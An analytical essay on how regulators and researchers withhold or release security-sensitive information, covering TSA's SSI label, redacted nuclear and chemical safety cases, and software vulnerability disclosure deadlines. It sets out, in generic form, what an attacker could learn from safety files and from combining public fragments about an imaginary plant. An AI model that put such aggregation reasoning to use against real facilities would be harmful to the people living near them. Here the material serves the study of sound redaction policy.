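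An accident file can easily contain SSI. Suppose a reinforced cockpit door jams after a crash and traps the pilots. Every airline needs to know about the hazard, but details of the lock may well be SSI. NTSB investigators can study the lock because their duties require it, but they cannot put the protected details in the public docket, and they must refer anyone who asks for those details to the TSA. The board can still announce that the door jams and recommend a new design. Without the protected details, outside engineers would find it harder to tell whether the new design had solved the problem.

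The review can also cause delay. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, and the NTSB published its findings in 2004, attributing the crash to the first officer's excessive use of the rudder. In *The Battle For Production of Aviation Security Documents* (c. 2006), Pounian complains that documents in the lawsuits over the crash had gone to the TSA for checking even though the case raised no security issue. The TSA had a large backlog, and companies had a strong reason to send it everything because they faced penalties for releasing SSI but not for requesting unnecessary reviews.

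### How officials used the label

The law forbids officials to use SSI labels to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. A bipartisan House Oversight Committee investigation in 2014 found that the TSA had labelled some information as SSI to keep it from the public, and at other times had released SSI against the advice of its own specialists.

The clearest example of overuse is the TSA's handling of a video of Jason Chaffetz, a congressman, going through an airport checkpoint. Several news organisations asked for the footage in 2009. The TSA's SSI office reviewed it and found nothing to protect, but other officials objected, and the agency blurred the part in which a screener patted Chaffetz down. In emails, the agency's chief counsel asked how quickly staff could mask the pat-down while she was still proposing a meeting about whether it was SSI.

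The TSA's Sensitive Security Information (SSI) office wanted to withhold images from the agency's body scanners because terrorists might use them to find weaknesses in the machines. The public affairs office posted some on the agency's blog in 2008 to calm public concern. The government later withheld 2,000 scanner images requested by a privacy group. A difference in what the images revealed might have justified this, but the SSI office had no written explanation of the earlier release and could not tell which other images to protect.

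In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, revealed that the TSA planned to take air marshals off some flights despite warnings of a hijacking plot. The information had no SSI label at the time. Members of Congress protested, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the plan and called it a mistake. Three years later the TSA labelled the information SSI and fired MacLean for disclosing it. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015, holding that a breach of an agency regulation did not remove his protection as a whistleblower.

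Much of the committee's evidence came from Andrew Colsky, a former head of the SSI office who had often clashed with senior officials. He admitted hearing some of it secondhand, including part of his claim that officials marked embarrassing scanner documents as SSI. The emails make his account of the video and the published images much stronger. The committee acknowledged improvements, including a new handbook in 2012 and training for all staff, but warned that political appointees could still easily bypass the SSI office.

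### The 9/11 families' documents

Families of passengers who died on 11 September 2001 sued the airlines and their security companies and asked for documents about airport screening. Pounian, whose law firm represents crash victims, contrasts their experience with the lawsuits over Lockerbie. In the 1992 Lockerbie trial, the FAA let the families' lawyers see selected Sensitive Security Information (SSI) in confidence. Government lawyers attended the trial, and the judge cleared the courtroom whenever SSI came up. The jury found that Pan Am's wilful misconduct had helped cause the bombing. The airline had not followed the FAA's security procedures, which were SSI.

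In 2002 the TSA seemed willing to accept a similar arrangement for the 9/11 cases. It changed its position in February 2004 and issued a formal refusal two years later. The agency argued that even controlled access would create a risk, and that wanting SSI only for a civil lawsuit did not justify that risk. The airlines' lawyers could already see SSI because they were advising companies with security duties. The lawyers defending Zacarias Moussaoui, a conspirator in the plot, in his criminal trial could also see it.

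The Lockerbie trial is good evidence that a court can examine old security procedures without publishing them, even though Pounian was arguing for one side. The TSA was reasonably concerned that some old procedures were still in use. That concern would justify withholding those procedures, but the agency also refused access to measures that the 9/11 Commission had already described publicly.

Congress changed the rule in October 2006, five years after the September 11 attacks, in the same act that set the three-year limit. A party to a civil case can now get access to sensitive security information (SSI) through its lawyer if it shows a substantial need and cannot obtain equivalent information without undue hardship. The judge must issue an order protecting the material, and the government can still block access by showing a risk of harm to the nation. None of the passengers' death cases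 reached a jury, and the last one settled in 2011.

### The Army's silent helicopter

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) rules restrict who can read a document, but in the 2025 collision over Washington, the Army was withholding an aircraft's position from pilots flying near it.

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was not using ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which transmits an aircraft's position to anyone with a receiver. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the Army flew without it because of security concerns. Aircraft in crowded airspace generally have to transmit, but FAA rules allow exceptions for sensitive government missions. The rules did not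 require anyone to carry ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them.

The NTSB announced its findings in January 2026. According to Guisbond's *NTSB publishes final report on January 2025 D.C. midair collision*, a report of roughly 400 pages followed the next month. The board mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and failing to act on evidence of the danger. It also criticised air traffic control for relying heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The Army helicopter's lack of ADS-B broadcasts was therefore only part of the problem. Controllers could still see the helicopter on radar, and the jet's pilots would have needed ADS-B In to benefit directly from its broadcasts.

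In Swire's terms, a position broadcast can greatly help both defenders and attackers. The Army cannot send it only to friendly pilots, because the signal is unencrypted and receivers are cheap. Secrecy makes sense for a helicopter carrying a senior official through a threatened area, but it is harder to justify for a training flight along a route that the FAA prints on public charts. The Army might argue that crews practice the missions they would fly in an emergency, so a long record of their training flights could reveal its plans. This is a reason to hide some training flights, but a weak one for hiding them all, especially near a busy airport at night.

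On 17 November 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. The deal followed months of negotiation over competing House and Senate bills that responded to the NTSB's 50 recommendations. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), Cruz said all planes in busy airspace would have to broadcast their location. Cantwell wanted military aircraft in shared airspace to meet the same standards as other aircraft. The military provisions were still under negotiation the next day, according to Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

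A workable exemption would probably have to name the missions that justify not broadcasting and exclude routine training. Congress would also need someone outside the Army to count how often crews used the exemption, since other pilots cannot report a missing broadcast from an aircraft they did not know was there.

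## Safety cases and certification files released in part

A certification file is the evidence a regulator examines before approving a design or letting a plant run. Unlike an accident docket, which describes one past failure, it describes hundreds that could happen. People who live near the plant have good reasons to read the file, but it could also help someone cause one of those failures. Regulators have tried several ways of releasing only part of such files.

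### What an attacker could use

The main document in the file is usually a safety case. For a nuclear power station, it has many chapters, on subjects such as the reactor core, cooling system, safety systems and electricity supply. Some of this information is useful to both safety reviewers and attackers.

| Part of the file | Use to a safety reader | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | Show whether one fire could destroy a pump and its backup | Show where to go |
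| Common points of failure | Show where the design needs a second line of protection | Show which single target defeats several protections |
| Override procedures | Show whether staff could leave protection off by mistake | Explain how to turn protection off |
| Response times | Show whether help arrives soon enough | Show how long an attack can last |
| Worst-case consequences | Tell neighbours what to prepare for | Show which plant would hurt the most people |

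A reassuring fact about a system's safety can also help an attacker. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that engineers design many railway and power systems to stop when something fails, so they are fairly easy to shut down deliberately.

### A public version with a closed annex

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators run a voluntary scheme, Generic Design Assessment, in which they examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. Under ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the company submitting the design must publish its safety and security cases on its own website, leaving out commercially confidential and security-sensitive material. The company and ONR agree at the start what the company will publish. The public can send comments to the company, which must respond to relevant ones. The regulators can read the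 withheld parts, and they publish their own assessments with redactions. Vehicle makers split their approval files in a similar way under UN Regulation 155.

The UK HPR1000, a reactor proposed by the Chinese company CGN and its partners, went through this process. According to UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*, the company published its submissions except for sensitive nuclear information, export-controlled information and commercial secrets. UK HPR1000's *Pre-Construction Safety Report (PCSR) V2* says the company itself decided what to redact. A company that makes this decision is tempted to hide too much. ONR tells companies to justify each protective marking and to avoid overprotecting information, though mainly because overprotection slows the assessment. The regulators must also consider the public interest when someone requests a document under freedom of information law, whatever its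 marking.

The regulators want to complete design assessments within two years. In *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, ONR promises a single new framework by spring 2027. The regulators are also reviewing how they involve the public.

### Screening a public library

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first kept its document library open to the public and later removed documents from it. It shut down its website on 10 October 2001 and reviewed thousands of documents, mostly about power reactors. In a letter to Congressman Edward Markey, the NRC (2004) listed eleven categories of documents it had not restored. They included emergency plans, risk models, data on spent fuel pools, abnormal operating procedures and documents giving the coordinates of facilities.

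That review paid little attention to research reactors and to companies that hold radioactive materials. When inquiries in October 2004 drew attention to documents about them, the NRC had no quick way to isolate the suspect files, so it closed its whole online library. Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* (2004) reported that the library held hundreds of thousands of records. The NRC began restoring reactor documents on 8 November, including its files on 102 proposed licence amendments. According to the NRC (2005), it did not restore another 70,000 documents that did not concern a particular plant until June 2005.

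The NRC described its standard for withholding documents in two ways. Its chairman's letter to Markey referred to documents that "could reasonably be expected to be useful to terrorists". A spokesman quoted in Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004) said staff would withhold anything that could "conceivably" be useful. The second standard would cover almost any engineering fact, because someone can always imagine a use for it.

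David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, told Nextgov that before September 2001 its members had warned the NRC several times about sensitive documents online, and that officials had usually agreed and removed them. Critics also used the library to check on the companies. During a hearing about the Catawba nuclear plant, the applicant revised its security plan without telling the group opposing it. UCS (2004) told the NRC that a UCS expert learned of the revision from a cover letter in the library, even though the protected attachment was missing.

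### Supervised reading rooms

About 11,500 US facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates how far beyond the facility a release could cause harm. In 1999 Congress restricted access to these analyses. The law also required the government to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism and how it would benefit the public, according to the EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000).

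The government set up EPA reading rooms at 55 federal sites. The EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* explains that visitors must show photo identification and may take notes but not make copies. They can see the analyses for ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, as well as for every facility whose danger zone reaches the area covered by their local emergency planning committee.

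The limit of ten facilities a month is ample for someone worried about a nearby plant, but one person would need about 96 years to view all 11,500 and rank them by the harm they could cause. A hundred people working together could do it in a year, though they would all have to show identification. The reading rooms are also a considerable inconvenience to honest readers. The EPA (2026) concedes in its latest proposal that even large states have few of them, generally far from the communities at risk.

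The government also redacts the analyses field by field. The rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets the EPA put details such as the chemical's concentration and the assumed wind speed online, but not how far the harm would reach. Companies sometimes undid this redaction by describing their worst cases in the plans' public executive summaries. In 2003 the EPA proposed removing those descriptions (ISHN, *EPA wants to revise risk management plans*, 2003).

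The EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* describes the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which is more useful for neighbours. A resident enters an address and learns whether a chemical accident could affect it. The system gives residents the information they need most urgently without publishing a list of the most dangerous plants.

The rules on public access to the rest of the plan have changed repeatedly. A 2017 rule required facilities to give hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days. The EPA repealed that requirement in 2019 on security grounds. In 2024 it adopted a narrower version for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility, and opened an online tool covering most of the unrestricted information. It took the tool offline in April 2025.

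In February 2026 the EPA proposed ending the right to request information from facilities and relying on a reduced version of the tool instead. This version would list chemicals, past accidents, emergency arrangements and planned exercises, but it would have no map and users could search it only by county or facility name. The public comment period closed on 11 May. In July 2026 the tool was still offline and the EPA had not issued a final rule.

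### Attestation by an assessor

An independent assessor can read the whole file and publish only a conclusion. At the end of a full design assessment, ONR may issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, valid for ten years, if it is confident that a company could build and operate the reactor safely and securely on a suitable site, subject to a later assessment of that site. ONR can also issue an interim version, which is more informative to the public because it lists significant problems that the company must solve before construction.

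Readers have to trust the assessor's competence and independence, and they need to know how much of the file the assessor examined. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines a sample of the safety case and charges the company for the work. This fee is less worrying than a private auditor's would be, because the company cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

In the US chemical industry, the 2024 rule added third-party audit requirements. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention* sets out two options for 2026. One would abolish these requirements, and the other would limit them to facilities with two accidents in five years and end them after ten years. Under either option, the public would have less independent assurance while also losing the right to request information.

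### A safety argument with one item removed

Suppose the operator of the imaginary chemical plant wants to show that an overfilled tank will cause a release less often than once in 1,000 years. The operator supports this claim with four smaller ones, then removes the override procedure from the public version.

| Claim | Evidence | Can the public still check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tank becomes dangerously full about once in ten years | Thirty years of records, with three such events | Yes |
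| Hidden failures disable the controller less than 0.9% of the time | Failure-rate table and yearly tests | Yes |
| The valve closes before the tank overflows | Timing tests | Yes |
| Technicians do not leave the shutdown suspended for long | Override procedure | No |

The first three claims still support the earlier estimate that hidden failures would cause one release in about 1,100 years. A reader can also calculate the limit on override time that the missing evidence has to establish. To meet the target, the shutdown can be out of action for at most 1% of the time. Hidden failures account for 0.876%, which leaves 0.124%, or about 11 hours a year, for overrides. If a technician forgets to remove an override for one 60-hour weekend each year, the expected rate rises to one release in about 640 years.

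The plant can fill most of this gap without publishing the procedure. It could state that a timer cancels the override after four hours and that technicians use the override twice a year. Eight hours of override a year gives one release in about 1,030 years, which just meets the target. An assessor who has read the procedure can then confirm that the timer works as described.

Deleting the whole fourth row would be much worse, because the remaining claims would look complete and a reader would conclude that the plant met its target comfortably. ONR's guidance calls the trail from claims to evidence a "golden thread". A redacted safety case should keep every claim on that thread visible and mark where the evidence is missing.

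These calculations cover forgetful technicians but not intruders. The plant would need a separate argument that an intruder could not reach the override, and the public would probably have to rely on an assessor to check most of that argument.

### Harmless fragments

A reviewer who checks each document separately can miss what several of them reveal together. Imagine that four documents about the plant are public:

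- A planning application shows where the control room is.
- A contractor's job advertisement says the yearly shutdown test is on the first Sunday in May.
- The safety case says technicians can suspend the shutdown for up to four hours.
- The town's emergency plan says the fire brigade needs 25 minutes to arrive on a Sunday.

Each document has a legitimate use, but an attacker who combines them can learn where to go, which day the protection is likely to be off and how long help will take to arrive. The date is the easiest of these details to protect, because the plant can change it and stop advertising it. Withholding the four-hour limit would do more harm, since the public needs that figure to check the safety argument.

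In 2019, the EPA argued that putting scattered facts in one place could give a fuller picture of a facility's weaknesses. It cited a 2000 Justice Department assessment, which found that criminals could use assembled public data to choose targets.

The concern that separate fragments could be combined is reasonable, but officials can use it to justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. They should at least have to identify the other fragments and say what the combination would reveal. They should also check whether they still control those fragments. The NRC (2006) acknowledged that papers it now considered sensitive remained in local public libraries, whose collections it did not control.

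The EPA's proposed data tool would keep individual facts public but make them harder to combine by removing the map and limiting searches. This might not slow a determined attacker much, since anyone can search one county after another. But a resident near a county line could easily miss a plant on the other side.

### The right to know

Supporters of openness can point to frequent accidents. Abby Chernila and Izzy Pacenza (2026), writing for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that campaigns for public access to environmental data, cite a tracker that counted 66 chemical incidents at regulated facilities in 2025. *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* also describes a March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, when the refinery's plan was already offline. State and local officials with access to the EPA's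 database could still have obtained the plan, so the neighbours probably lost more than the emergency services did. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, says that more than 177 million Americans live in at least one worst-case zone.

There is some evidence that information helps. The EPA cites a 2025 research review which found that educating people before an emergency improved their knowledge and their intention to act. Stronger intentions are weaker evidence than a drop in injuries would be, but injuries would be hard to compare reliably because serious releases are rare.

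The security objection depends mainly on how bad an attack could be. The Justice Department's assessment found that in almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, more than 1,000 people lived within range. Not all of them would be hurt, but injuring even a small share would have made an attack one of the worst in US history at that time. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, told the EPA that too much transparency can undermine national security.

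The record of attacks gives less support to secrecy. The EPA cites a database of 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, which lists no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. The agency also says it knows of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to crime. Chernila and Pacenza conclude that the EPA has not justified the restrictions.

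However, the government made the worst-case analyses hard to obtain for most of those years, and the online tool was available for only about a year. The lack of attacks is therefore good evidence that attacks are rare, but weak evidence that publishing everything would be safe. The case for publishing basic facts is much stronger. Neighbours need to know which chemicals a plant holds, how they would receive a warning and whether to shelter or leave. An attacker gains relatively little from most of this. The number of people within range of each plant is more useful for choosing a target than for planning an escape, so restricting that figure is easier to defend.

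### What a sound redaction needs

Although readers of a redacted document cannot judge the missing text, they can judge how someone decided to remove it if the document gives a reason, a name and a review date. This includes readers of the safety reports that some AI companies release with passages removed.

Whoever withholds a passage should give a reason specific to that passage and say whether the aim is to hinder attackers, protect a person or protect a business. ONR's requirement that companies justify their markings helps the public only if the justification appears in the public version. The NRC explained its withdrawals badly. In November 2001, Markey asked which documents it had withdrawn and why. Three years later, he received a list of eleven categories, with one general reason for all of them. One category was simply "Various NUREG reports", which refers to the NRC's series of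 technical publications.

The name should belong to someone who has read the original and can answer for the decision. British practice falls short of this. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) conceals its author's name and lists its recipients only by job title. ONR may have good reasons to protect its staff, but readers cannot tell from a job title whether the person had the right expertise or a conflict of interest. If publishing the name would put someone at risk, an outside body could hold it and investigate complaints.

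A review date keeps an old judgement from standing by default. ONR's *Classification Policy for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2021) set its next major review for November 2026, but the EPA was still relying in 2026 on an assessment of terrorism from April 2000. A review should also be held early if the information leaks or the equipment changes.

For the imaginary plant, an adequate notice might read: "We have removed the override steps and access code because an intruder could use them to disable the shutdown. Maria Jensen, an independent assessor, has read the full procedure and confirmed the four-hour limit. We will review this decision in three years, or sooner if we replace the controller."

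## Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Coordinated disclosure usually has six steps, and a deadline limits how long the software's maker can spend on the early ones. Suppose a researcher finds the malformed message that freezes the imaginary plant's controller.

1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the manufacturer a technical description and says when she will publish.
2. **Confirmation.** The manufacturer's engineers try to reproduce the freeze. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reminds them that a report is "a claim, not a verdict", since it may describe a duplicate, a harmless bug or nothing at all.
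3. **Fix.** The engineers write a patch and test it, ideally with the researcher's help, because first patches are sometimes incomplete.
4. **Identifier.** Someone reserves a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw. For its own software, OpenAI often reserves the number soon after confirming a flaw but keeps it private until disclosure.
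5. **Advisory.** The manufacturer tells users which versions have the flaw and what to install.
6. **Technical detail.** The researcher explains how the flaw works, perhaps with demonstration code.

Users then have to install the fix. Even Google's Chrome browser, which downloads updates automatically, applies a fix only when the user restarts it.

People disagree about how much to announce before a fix exists. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language used by many websites, advises maintainers to reveal only that a security release is coming and its date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now publishes the maker, the product and the report date within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This helps companies that build on the product prepare for a fix. It might also help attackers find the flaw if the product is a small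 program with one function, though naming a product as large as Windows gives them almost no help.

### What a deadline does to makers and users

Without a disclosure deadline, a software maker decides how long users remain exposed to a flaw. Project Zero's researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade before the team existed. Project Zero (2019) recalls in its FAQ that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

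According to Project Zero's records, updated in July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015 within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. About an eighth of the fixes arrived in the two weeks after the deadline, which suggests that makers plan around the deadline. Monthly release schedules probably explain some of these late fixes.

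Project Zero also says that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The results are encouraging, but makers were improving their update systems anyway, and there was no comparison group without deadlines. Some of the speed may also have come from delaying other work, since Project Zero accepts that some makers put its reports ahead of those that had no deadline.

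Publication puts users without a patch at greater risk, but Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers. Its reports usually described only one of the flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to put together the rest could probably have found another way in.

In 2020, Project Zero published details of a flaw on day 90 even if the maker had fixed it much earlier, hoping that makers would release fixes sooner to give users more time. Willis (2021) reported that makers did not become much faster and still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. From 2021, Project Zero therefore waited 30 days after a fix to publish details, provided the maker had met the deadline. Willis acknowledged that the delay would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test the fix and detect attacks.

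### Project Zero's new deadlines

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero went back to a fixed disclosure deadline. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish a flaw's details 90 days after a report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. There is no longer a grace period.

Silvanovich gives three reasons, all connected with AI. Attackers can find and exploit flaws faster, and are more likely to find the same ones as Project Zero. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so she thinks withholding details for 30 days creates "a false sense of secrecy". Finally, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with makers about whether each one counts as fixed.

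Project Zero consulted the makers that receive most of its reports. Their main concern was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws while makers were still improving their processes. Some also warned that strict deadlines would lead makers to fix minor flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. Others feared that makers who could not meet the deadline would stop trying. The gradual timetable mainly addresses the first and third concerns. It does less about the second, because a maker with too few engineers to fix every flaw will still be tempted to start with those that have deadlines.

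As a rough estimate from the old records, Project Zero would have published 298 of the 1,927 flaws (15%) before a fix, instead of 60, if makers had worked at the same pace without a grace period. Makers might have worked faster without one, but the next two cuts will require much more of them.

Faster exploitation also weakens Project Zero's old reassurance about unfixed flaws, because publishing a flaw without a fix does more harm if AI can quickly turn the report into a working attack. There is still a case for shorter deadlines, because the same tools help attackers who never see the report. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, which is why the deadlines are being shortened gradually.

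Project Zero makes a few exceptions. It normally allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. It may also wait longer when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it has waited longer five times in 12 years. One case was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

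### Anthropic's new deadlines

Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, announced that it would also shorten its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

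Anthropic says its old policy assumed slow fixes and rare rediscovery, and that both assumptions are now wrong. AI can help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

The table shows when full technical details would normally appear, without extensions or exceptions.

| Policy | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 80 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 90 |
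| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | Day 65 | Day 125 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws reported from 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Project Zero's current rule gives users 70 days to install a fix released on day 20, compared with 30 days under the old rule. If the software maker takes 80 days to release a fix, users get only 10 days to install it. The fixed date therefore rewards quick makers at first, but most of that reward disappears when the deadline falls to 30 days.

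Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether secrecy is useful after a flaw is fixed. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to update. Project Zero doubts that secrecy helps at that point, which seems right for skilled attackers. A wait may still slow people who depend on published instructions, although AI tools are making those people more capable.

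They also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it, so every flaw should have the same deadline. That is a good reason not to assume minor flaws will stay secret longer. But a maintainer who can fix only one flaw this week should fix the more dangerous one, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is also more flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. For software that is hard to deploy, including critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the maker. This makes sense for plants that install updates only during shutdowns. However, the policy sets no maximum length for these timetables, so a slow maker could use the exception to stall.

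It may also be hard to tell when the exception applies. Anthropic's published findings include a serious flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Its maintainers might release a fix within a month, but manufacturers would then have to add it to their products, and plants would have to install it. Anthropic can extend its wait when deployment is unusually complex, but it would first need to know which products contain the library.

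Anthropic has not always enforced its deadlines. It is still holding reports of serious flaws that are more than 90 days old, and has given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The new policy does not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, also notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to them.

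### How many flaws AI is finding

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real.

Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 open source projects. It sent 3,225 of these without having the outside firms check them, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, fixed 629 of the flaws.

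*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, lists totals of 1,596 reports and 97 fixes on 22 May. The proportion fixed had since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic sent roughly 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had.

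This comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals and maintainers may decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing. Still, a shorter deadline cannot do much for a project with no spare engineers. In a May update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic now tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, and includes a suggested fix where it can.

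Other sources also show the increase. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Claude had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, counted flaws published by 21 large software organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many serious ones in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April. Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the jump.

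The evidence on rediscovery is thinner. Anthropic says the rate is rising but gives no figure. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two security companies, Wiz and Calif, independently found the same serious flaw in PHP, Calif with an OpenAI model. VulnCheck, another security company, points to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another firm had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* found that many flaws turned up only in AI searches or only in fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Attackers and defenders who use different tools may therefore find fewer of the same flaws than Anthropic expects. The rediscovery rates in older studies are probably too low now, but nobody has published a good replacement.

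Anthropic's dashboard also lets it commit to a finding without revealing it. Anthropic runs the details of each flaw through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can realistically work backwards from the string to the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can run the same function on them and check that the result matches. Changing even one letter would produce a different string, so a match is good evidence that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding. It is weaker evidence of when the finding was made, because Anthropic takes the date from its own records.

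### Compulsory reporting in the European Union

Deadlines set by finders are voluntary, and when a maker discovers a flaw itself, there is no finder to set one. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, has legally required makers to tell the authorities when they learn that someone is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must also report severe security incidents.

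The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three steps for an exploited flaw:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

If the controller's manufacturer learns at nine on Monday morning that criminals are freezing its controllers, the early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the fuller notification by nine on Thursday. If a fix takes 40 days, the final report is due by day 54. If the manufacturer never produces a fix, the final report never comes due. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that the Act doesn't strictly require manufacturers to fix reported flaws until its remaining rules apply in December 2027.

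The duty covers products that were already on sale and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products the maker no longer supports. Makers must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves, but the authorities usually keep the reports private.

Makers file their reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to the computer security incident response team in the country where the maker has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The response team must pass it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

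The first team can delay this in exceptional circumstances if it has justified security grounds. Article 16 of the Act says that these can include a coordinated disclosure that is still under way, and limits the delay to what is strictly necessary. ENISA itself may receive only an outline in three rarer cases, which the maker has to identify:

- attackers seem to have exploited the flaw only in the first team's country
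- sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests
- sharing it would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

Article 2 of the Act excludes several kinds of product that have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment. If attackers exploit the same faulty component in a plant controller and an infusion pump, the Act requires only the controller's maker to report it. Other laws may require the pump's maker to report it too, possibly to a different authority and on a different timetable.

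### China's rule and the danger of a store of flaws

China adopted a broader rule in 2021. Its regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products require makers to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The regulations also restrict what independent researchers can do.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 regulations |
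|---|---|---|
| When a maker must report | It learns that someone is exploiting a flaw | It learns of a flaw |
| First report due | 24 hours | Two days |
| Publication by researchers before a fix | The Act does not ban it | Generally banned without official involvement |
| Sharing unpublished flaws abroad | The Act does not ban it | Banned, except with the product's maker |

The Chinese rule gives the government early knowledge of flaws that it could use against other countries. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shared reports with bodies including part of China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that the intelligence service could get the information, but it is much harder to prove that a particular attack began with a compulsory report.

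In October 2023, while politicians were still negotiating the EU's law, dozens of security experts raised a similar worry in an open letter. They warned that the law would give many government agencies access to a live database of unfixed flaws. Spies or criminals might break into the database, and governments might use the flaws for surveillance.

Two features of the final Act reduce this risk. Some attackers already know about every exploited flaw in the database, though a thief could still learn about flaws that only one group had been using. Makers also don't have to give a full technical description until the final report, when a remedy exists. Before then, they have to report only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, according to Werry and colleagues' list of the form's fields. That might still help a skilled attacker who has a copy of the product.

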